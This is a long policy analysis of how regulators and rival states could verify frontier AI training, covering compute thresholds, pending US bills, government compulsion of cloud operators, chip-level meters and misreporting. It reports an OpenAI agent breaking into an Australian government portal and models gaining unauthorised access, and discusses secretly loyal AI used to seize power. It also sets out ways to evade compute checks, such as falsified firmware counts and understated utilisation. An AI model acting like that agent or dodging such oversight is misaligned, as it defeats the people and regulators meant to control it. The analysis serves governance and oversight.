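An operator can depend on a tenant without owning any of it. If the operator has built a campus for one developer, it may struggle to find another customer for a hundred thousand chips, and the developer's failure could leave it with large debts. A regulator could consider how much of the operator's revenue comes from the tenant, as well as equity and in-house laboratories, and demand more outside checking where the ties were closest.

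### What counts as dangerous training

The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on what the law forbids. The simplest rule applies to training runs above a compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Crossing the threshold doesn't make a model dangerous, and most laws only attach duties to it. A company could try to avoid those duties by keeping its official compute total low, so the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. To check the total, an inspector would need records of all the work on a model, possibly from several sites and many months.

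Under a pause or ban, the training run itself would be the offence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to that request, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. That could help officials decide when to call for a pause, but they would need other evidence to tell whether a particular company was complying.

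Secret training would be most tempting during a pause, because a company that kept going could overtake rivals that had stopped. Evidence of it would have to arrive quickly, because after three months the model might be finished, and stopping the chips would not remove it.

A company can also train a model lawfully and use it only internally, without disclosing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most capable systems may do much of their work inside the companies that build them, especially in AI research. If such a system sped up the development of its successors, the company could gain a large lead before outsiders knew the system existed. It might also lose control of the system with nobody outside in a position to respond.

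In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. Leaders would normally need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, but AI systems that did their work might not refuse. The danger would be greater if someone had secretly made the systems loyal to one person or group.

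Critics doubt that a better model in a data centre translates so directly into power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is usually much slower than invention. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would itself concentrate power. This is a serious objection to expensive licensing schemes, which the largest operators could most easily afford.

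The argument from slow adoption is less convincing for internal use, because the developer does not have to wait for customers. Some harms also don't require anyone else to adopt the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that AI models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. These incidents are much less serious than a seizure of power, but they are a reason to examine models before a company uses them internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for such examinations in a September letter with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations.

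### Rules that already bind the developer

A hyperscaler could reply that none of this requires rules about chips, because the law can regulate a company like Google as an AI developer. Such rules apply whether a company trains on its own TPUs or on rented Nvidia chips. They also address what a model can do, which nobody can determine from the number of operations used to train it, so they may catch a dangerous model that a more efficient method produced with little compute. If these rules worked, regulating the same company again as a chip operator might add only paperwork.

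Lawmakers have made considerable progress on rules of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers of frontier models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The laws and bills differ more over who checks that a developer has done what it promised.

| Law or bill | Models kept inside the company | Who checks the company's answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Partly covered; excludes research before a model reaches the market | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models |
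| California's SB 53, in force | Large developers send summaries of their own risk assessments | State officials; no compulsory outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The company's safety framework must cover internal use | Independent auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| MONITOR Act, introduced December 2026 | Approval applies to release | Independent verification organisations |
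| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Testing before internal use as well as release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company developing it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, request access to the source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

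These powers are substantial, but the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. An introductory passage also exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could argue about how this applies to a powerful model that a company uses for its own AI research, and the Commission would have to know about the model before it could use these powers.

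California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The larger developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little money for a hyperscaler.

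The state therefore learns about an internal model mainly from the company that owns it. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They support the law as a first step but think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

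### Three federal bills

Congress had three major bills on frontier AI before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which would exclude a model that Google kept for itself. However, a large developer's safety framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The bill also defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing or using a model, so the company could not ignore a model because it had no customers.

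Each year, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. If operators had to meet the same standard before checking their tenants, Amazon could not check Anthropic while it owned a stake in the company, and Google could not check itself.

The very largest developers would also face assessment by licensed organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. These organisations would judge whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. They could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. That would give them a reason to be strict that an operator checking its own training lacks.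 Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as having no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the company's claims, as under FRONTIER. In September, Schiff had also praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Requiring approval for releases gives a company a strong reason to cooperate if it wants to sell a model, but less reason if it is content to use the model itself.

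A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the bill on 19 November, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

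Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Evidence from outside the company

An independent auditor does not solve the problem if the company decides what the auditor sees. Suppose Google gives an auditor a list of five frontier models and full access to each. The auditor can examine all five carefully and still not know that there is a sixth. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company leaves debts out of its accounts, so they look for evidence elsewhere, for instance by asking banks and suppliers what the company owes them.

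An auditor of AI training could ask Google to account for all its computing capacity. The work on the five models, cloud customers' usage, other internal work and idle time should add up to the machines' total capacity. The accounting would have to be precise, because a three-month run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could take less than 1% of Google's TPU capacity, and a 2% error could conceal it. Google would also supply most of the figures unless the auditor could independently measure what the chips did.

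A frontier training run involves many engineers, and one of them may report it, giving a regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the company's figures. ARI and the other signatories of the September letter cite several whistleblower accounts among their reasons for asking Congress to act. But a whistleblower has to know about the run, recognise that it is unlawful and be willing to risk their career, and a company can limit the number of people who know. A regulator therefore can't count on receiving a report or treat the absence of one as proof of compliance.

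Government evaluators with offices inside the company would be a more dependable source. They could check the list of models against the software that assigns jobs to machines, question engineers and visit at short notice. The reply about developer rules is convincing if the evaluators have these powers and use them. If they only test the models the company brings to them, they can't tell whether it has left any out, and neither can the auditor with the list of five.

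They would also need enough staff. Commenting on one proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a requirement for government assessment would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also suggests that the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few laboratories, a regulator could place a permanent team of evaluators inside each one, which it could not do for every company that uses AI.

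Developer rules can therefore work without chip-level mechanisms, but they need evidence that someone other than the company has gathered or tested. The choice of evidence matters most for a rule that limits training itself. Under the SAFE draft, CAISI could require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which include compute. If CAISI capped the compute Google could use to develop a model, its evaluators would need to know how much work the TPUs had done, and they would have to start with Google's own count.

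## When a government can compel the operator

US government evaluators inside Google could check the company's count of TPU work. Their checks would not reassure anyone who distrusted that government, such as a rival state that had signed a treaty with it. A government may want a forbidden training run to go ahead, for its armed forces or to keep a lead over a rival, and it can order the operator to help. It might demand data or a finished model, or make the operator run work for the state. It might also forbid the operator to tell anyone about either.

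### Orders to hand over data or models

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 ended the US government's dispute with Microsoft, which had refused to produce emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider that receives a valid US warrant or court order must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. This can include files that a customer stores in the cloud, such as those that make up a trained model. The Act doesn't require the provider to decrypt data, so a customer who holds the only keys keeps some protection.

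In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened. His answer is good evidence that US law allows such demands, though only weak evidence of how often officials make them. A French regulator that relied on Microsoft's records would be relying on a company that must also obey the US government.

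Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies direct communications companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed the best-known example, the PRISM programme, which drew on data from Microsoft, Google and others. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help to most service providers with access to equipment that stores or carries communications, a description that fits many data centres.

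The programme expired in June 2026, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension had failed, with opposition from both parties. By November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pressing to renew the power before the new Congress met, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The lapse gives a foreign verifier little reassurance, because Congress could restore the power in the annual defence bill and AI chips stay in use for years.

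China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help, and neither article mentions a court. Public examples of the law's use are hard to find, which could be because its use is kept secret or because officials rarely invoke it.

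In January 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court cited Chinese laws that require the owner to assist with intelligence work, and it did not demand proof that China had already used them to obtain American users' data. A verifier would similarly have to judge an operator by what its government could order it to do.

### Orders to run work for the state

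The Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War, gives the president power over what companies supply and to whom. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two parts of the act's main power. The president can make a company fill government orders before anyone else's, and agencies regularly use this power, including for software and IT services. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

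The government could use a priority order to put a military training run ahead of every tenant's work. Microsoft and Amazon already rent out machines, so such an order would have a stronger legal basis than a demand for a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Meta, which has no cloud division, might try to rely on that exception. Another provision shields companies from damages for what they do to comply with an order, so a tenant whose work was displaced would probably have no claim.

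The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that year's stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date to 11 December. The extension appears to be in force, since President Trump signed the stopgap law in early September and the Energy Department announced new funding under the Act on 8 October. Congress would have to act again within days to keep most of these powers.

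In February 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic that it could invoke the Act and use the company's software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed.

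Rozenshtein thought the legal answer would depend on exactly what the government demanded. Demanding the existing model without the contractual limits might count as a change of terms, which the broad allocation power arguably permits. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would look more like demanding a new product, and Anthropic could object that this violated its freedom of speech. A government that wanted a forbidden training run could avoid that objection by bringing its own developers and ordering the operator only to supply the machines.

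Hegseth then tried another form of pressure, directing the Pentagon on 27 February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's orders also banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Read literally, that ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and rent Anthropic most of its computing power. A government can therefore threaten a developer through its cloud operators, which have their own government contracts to protect.

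Two courts have reached different conclusions about these measures. The California court called the government's record "slim". In August it found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a parallel designation made under a different law. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September, finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

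The vote was two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because since 2018 that court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

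Anthropic refused, and its case shows that a US company can fight the government in public. But almost seven months passed between Hegseth's directive and the appeals ruling, long enough for two three-month training runs. Courts can sometimes block an order within days, as Rozenshtein notes, but an operator that obeyed while it waited for a final judgment could finish training the model before the ruling.

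### Orders to stay silent

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to maintain the ability to provide data, including by changing its product to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without permission. Ministers can also send a notice to a company outside the UK.

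In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice, covering the encrypted backups of users worldwide. Two weeks later Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from UK customers. In April a tribunal rejected the government's request to keep the bare details of Apple's legal challenge secret. The US Director of National Intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new notice limited to British users' data.

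The public learned of the first notice through a leak, and Apple's withdrawal of the feature gave customers a further hint. An operator that was secretly training a model for its government might have no public product to withdraw. A foreign verifier would notice if the operator stopped sending reports, so the government would need it to keep sending reports that looked normal. A law against disclosure does not necessarily authorise an order to lie, and the operator's lawyers might object. However, the operator could make its list of training runs false just by leaving out the secret one.

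### The condition for resisting a state

A signed count from the chip might seem to solve this problem, since a minister can't threaten a processor. But people write its firmware, keep its keys and pass on its results, and a government can give orders to people. The argument has four steps:

1. A chip-level mechanism gives the verifier evidence only if its report depends on what the chip really did.
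2. Anyone who can alter the circuits or firmware can break that connection. Anyone who holds the signing key can produce a false report without using the chip. Anyone who controls the report's route to the verifier can stop it from arriving.
3. A state can compel the people and companies within its reach, and it can forbid them to talk about it.
4. A chip-level mechanism therefore resists a state only if no one that state can compel is able to alter it, hold its keys alone or suppress its output.

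If Google held half of a key and Microsoft held the other half, neither company could sign without the other. That would protect a regulator against a dishonest Google, but not a foreign state against the US government, which could order both companies to cooperate. To protect the foreign state, someone the US government could not compel would have to hold one of the halves.

Deciding which companies a state can compel is also hard. A foreign neocloud that depends on American chips may obey a US request that has no legal force in its own country, and a domestic company may defy its government, as Anthropic did. A cautious verifier would assume that a state can compel any company that depends on it for contracts or supplies.

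Even a mechanism that met the condition might fail, because a state can also steal a key or break open a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that anyone trying to cheat works for a well-resourced state, and identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main weakness of remote location checks. With the key, a state could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

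A mechanism run by a domestic regulator does not meet the condition against that regulator's own government. Suppose CAISI required a meter in every TPU, kept the keys itself and had Google write the firmware. The president could tell CAISI to ignore a secret military programme and could order Google to install different firmware on the chips it used. Congress could pass a law making CAISI independent, but could also change that law later.

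The meter would still let the government check Google, which is what a domestic regulator mainly wants. It could also help one part of the government check another, because a judge or a congressional committee might demand the readings. A secret exemption would need more people to cooperate, and one of them might talk. If the government is already run by the kind of small group that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the meter offers less protection.

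### Two states and a forbidden training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each wants proof that the other's hyperscalers are complying. Each country has one hyperscaler with a million H100-equivalents. A secret run on 30,000 of them would take a little over three months and use only 3% of the operator's machines.

In the simplest arrangement, each country's own chip designer builds a meter into its chips. The US government could order its designer to write firmware that counts one operation in ten, and order the operator to install it on the 30,000 chips. China would then receive a validly signed total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. China could deceive the United States in the same way. Each government would know this, so the meters would give neither any assurance.

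China could instead build the meter for American chips, so that the US government could no longer falsify the count by ordering American companies to misreport it. But the US would have to accept a Chinese device inside its most valuable data centres, where the device might copy secrets or stop the machines. China would have the same objection to an American meter.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that rival states could share. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor, which monitors the data and instructions passing in and out. It could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total or how the model works. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored. The power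 to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the two states also split the keys and jointly supervised manufacture, neither could change the count by ordering its own companies to do so.

| Who controls the US chips' meter | What the US government could order | What a clean report would tell China |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | A false count with a valid signature | Very little |
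| Chinese companies | Disconnection of the chips, but not a false count | The metered chips complied, but the United States would probably never accept the meter |
| Both states jointly | Disconnection of the chips, but not a false count | The metered chips complied, if nobody has defeated the enclosure |

Under joint control, the US government could still order the operator to disconnect chips from the network and use them for a secret run. China would treat missing reports as a warning, so the outcome would depend on how quickly it noticed. With weekly reports, it would notice when the run was about 7% complete. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also stop working unless they received regular firmware updates, for example every three months. On their own, these updates would be too slow, because the run could be nearly finished when the next one was due.

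The operator could also pass off deliberate disconnections as ordinary breakdowns. If the treaty allowed 2% of chips to be out of contact, the operator could disconnect 20,000, enough to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under five months. To counter this, the guarantee processor could stop a chip from running without contact, or inspectors could ask to see the chips reported as broken.

The shared mechanism also covers only the chips that contain it. Millions of older chips do not, and neither state could assume that the other had declared every chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they thought most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research. The two states would therefore also need inspections and other checks outside the chip.

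A state could still leave the treaty openly, seize the chips and try to remove the enclosures, but the other state would at least know that the agreement had ended. While the agreement lasted, the mechanism could bind the US government in a way that no American regulator's mechanism could, because China would have to approve any change. Many Americans would see that as a strong reason to reject the mechanism.

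### Chip controls as instruments of the state

China had already objected to foreign control over its chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability, and Nvidia denied that anyone could remotely access or control its chips.

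China had commercial reasons to cast doubt on the H20, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its suspicion of American controls in American chips had some basis, because Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act less than three months earlier. People in Washington might see reporting a chip's location to US officials as modest export enforcement, but a buyer in Beijing could reasonably see it as surveillance and wonder what a later firmware update would add.

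A few days after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly rejected both backdoors and "kill switches", which are hidden controls for disabling a chip remotely. He argued that these would be permanent weaknesses that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s while keeping a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted a product that the government could unlock.

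Reber did not object to software that customers choose to install, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool fits that exception less well now that the company has said foreign neoclouds must use it. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips they believe the US government can switch off. Its security argument is still strong, because anyone who stole the authority to disable a million chips could do enormous damage, and a government can't guarantee that only its own officials will ever have that authority.

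Petrie and colleagues try to avoid a remote kill switch. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the chip's secrets and could permanently disable the chip, but nobody could trigger this remotely. Compulsory firmware updates could still have an effect similar to a kill switch, because whoever approves them could stop the chips by withholding approval. One of the possible baseline rules they list is that the mechanism must always allow certain workloads. This could protect hospitals or small companies, but it would help a frontier developer less in a dispute with its government.

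To designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Hegseth had to act publicly, and the government had to defend the decision in court. If Anthropic's chips had needed a government licence that expired every three months, officials could have stopped its training by not renewing the licence. Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge to order a renewal while its rented chips stood idle. A government could pressure any developer this way without giving the real reason.

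Governments already have other ways to stop a company's computing, such as imposing sanctions, blocking chip deliveries or sending police to a data centre. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court itself. If officials can already achieve such results by ordering the operator to act, a chip-level control adds less power than it appears to.

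Government orders to a cloud operator need people to carry them out. Microsoft's lawyers can ask whether an order is valid, engineers can refuse, and someone can tell a journalist. A licence built into the chip could work without any of them, and the operator would no longer be free to disobey. That is useful if the operator is hiding a forbidden run, but dangerous if the government is abusing its power. The danger is a good reason to prefer mechanisms that only measure what a chip does, unless the rule can't work without a way to stop the chip.

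### Constitutional limits on monitoring

Measurements can also give a government too much power, for instance if they expose a tenant's private work. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how far the US Constitution limits that power. One of its examples is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud operators to report foreigners' large training runs if the models could help with cyberattacks. To judge this, an operator might have to examine the customer's data or the model itself.

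The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but under the *third-party doctrine* it gives little protection to information that people voluntarily hand to a company. Lu argues that the doctrine may leave usage figures open to the government but should not extend to encrypted content, because a customer who uses encryption and confidential computing has taken active steps to keep even the operator out. The amendment might also apply if the government made Amazon do the searching. A court could treat Amazon as the government's agent if the company had no purpose of its own for monitoring the data.

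The First Amendment's protection of free speech could help the operator resist some government demands. Lu thinks the government can probably require reports of routine facts, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run. A duty to give a subjective opinion about a model's danger is more questionable. An order to write a decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional, because code can count as speech and the government would be forcing the company to speak.

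Courts have not settled this last point. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, then withdrew its request after finding another way in. Rozenshtein notes that a New York judge rejected a similar demand, but the government had relied on a law with no express power to compel production. It would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act.

Lu is mainly concerned with a cloud operator's customers. When Google trains its own model, it has no tenant whose privacy it has promised to protect, but it still has its own constitutional rights. Under Lu's distinction, a duty to report total FLOP would be safer, as would a chip-level meter that reported only that total. Google or Nvidia might have a better case against an order to write kill-switch firmware, by analogy with the decryption tool.

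These protections depend on American courts and mostly benefit people and companies in the United States. A Chinese company that buys an H20 can't count on them. It would have more reason to trust a mechanism that its own engineers could inspect and that the US government couldn't change on its own.

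## When the operator's reports are wrong

An operator can send a regulator a wrong report without a government ordering it to, and even without meaning to. Suppose a law requires every operator to submit a quarterly list of all training runs on its machines above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run might be missing because a clerk booked it to the wrong project, because the company's lawyers read the form narrowly, or because an executive told staff to record it as something else. It might also appear two quarters late. The regulator sees the same incomplete list in each case, but the remedies differ.

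### Error, omission, delay and falsehood

Penalties do little against an honest error, because nobody decides to make one. They can make a company check its records more carefully, but heavy fines for every mistake also give staff a reason to hide the ones they find. US aviation authorities waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and a compute regulator could do the same. Audits work better here because the company isn't trying to hide anything, and an auditor who compares two sets of records has a fair chance of finding the mismatch.

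A report with an *omission* leaves out something important, though every statement in it may be true. A fine is hard to justify if nobody asked for the missing information. A regulator can require an executive to certify that the report is complete, as US law does for company accounts. An auditor helps only if the operator lets them look beyond the report.

*Late disclosure* is the easiest to punish, since the dates are usually easy to prove and the fine can grow daily. But many deadlines start only when the company learns of the problem, so a company can delay the deadline by not looking very hard for problems.

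The chance of getting caught deters deliberate false reporting more than the size of the penalty does. A company that plans to lie will also prepare its records to support the lie, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the company.

### How small a false report can be

The number of chips in a training run follows from a simple formula:

Chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds)

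An H100's peak rate at 16-bit precision is 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second. At 34% utilisation, a slightly more cautious assumption than the 40% in the earlier examples, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore needs about 38,000 H100s. That is 3.8% of a fleet of a million chips, and less than 1% of a fleet of five million, roughly the number Google owned at the end of 2025.

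A company that spread the same run over a year would need only about 9,400 H100s, or 0.2% of the larger fleet. The operator also doesn't have to hide any chips. It can declare all of them and describe the work as something else, or understate their utilisation. An understatement of one percentage point, which an honest engineer could easily make by mistake, would be enough for the 90-day run. At a reported 33% utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just below the threshold.

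Fleet records contain much larger discrepancies for innocent reasons. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that vendors often deliver chips to a server assembler first, and that installation can take weeks or months more. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026, or about 22,000 a day. If they all went to one operator and took three weeks to install, about 460,000 H100-equivalents would be sold but not yet running at any moment, twelve times as many as the secret run needs. Joint ownership can also cause discrepancies, because two partners might both count the same building, or both leave it out because each assumes the other counted it.

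The operator's own inventory should be far more accurate than an outsider's estimate, because the operator has to know where each machine is to repair it. An auditor with access to that inventory can also check individual chips instead of relying on totals. If the auditor picks 300 chips at random from a fleet of five million, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 38,000. But detecting it depends on what the auditor can learn about each chip. If the operator's job records are the only evidence and someone has altered them, none of the 300 will look suspicious.

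### What AI developers have reported about themselves

No public case shows an operator lying to a regulator about a training run. The closest evidence about AI comes from developers, and most of it concerns safety.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic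 risk was low and also thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

This was a mild omission. The published wording was close to the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. Estimating the speed of research also takes judgement, and Brinsa notes that METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A FLOP total leaves less room for honest disagreement, so a discrepancy in one would be more suspicious.

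METR examined records and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An operator could object to publishing its training records for the same reason, although a regulator could read them in confidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access, working only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A reviewer who sees only a report can spot weak arguments in it but is unlikely to discover facts it omits.

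Anthropic also appears to have made an honest error. It runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters were off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had not noticed, and it revised an earlier risk rating once it had, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. A bigger fine would hardly have helped, because Anthropic believed its safeguards were working, but a routine test of the filters might have exposed the gap within days.

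The main problem with OpenAI's report of a breach in Australia was that it came late. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

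The email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A 15-day deadline like California's might have saved two weeks if it had run from 12 August. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the breach. Services Australia's security team first saw the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. By then 92 days had passed since the breach, longer than the whole training run in the example.

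OpenAI had to search an enormous number of runs for a few minutes of bad behaviour. An operator could much more easily find a job that occupied 38,000 chips for three months, and would struggle to claim for long that it didn't know about it.

### What a cloud operator missed and what it left out

Microsoft's review of how the Israeli military used its services is closer to the duties that governments want to give operators. In May 2025, after press reports and complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance, which those terms forbid.

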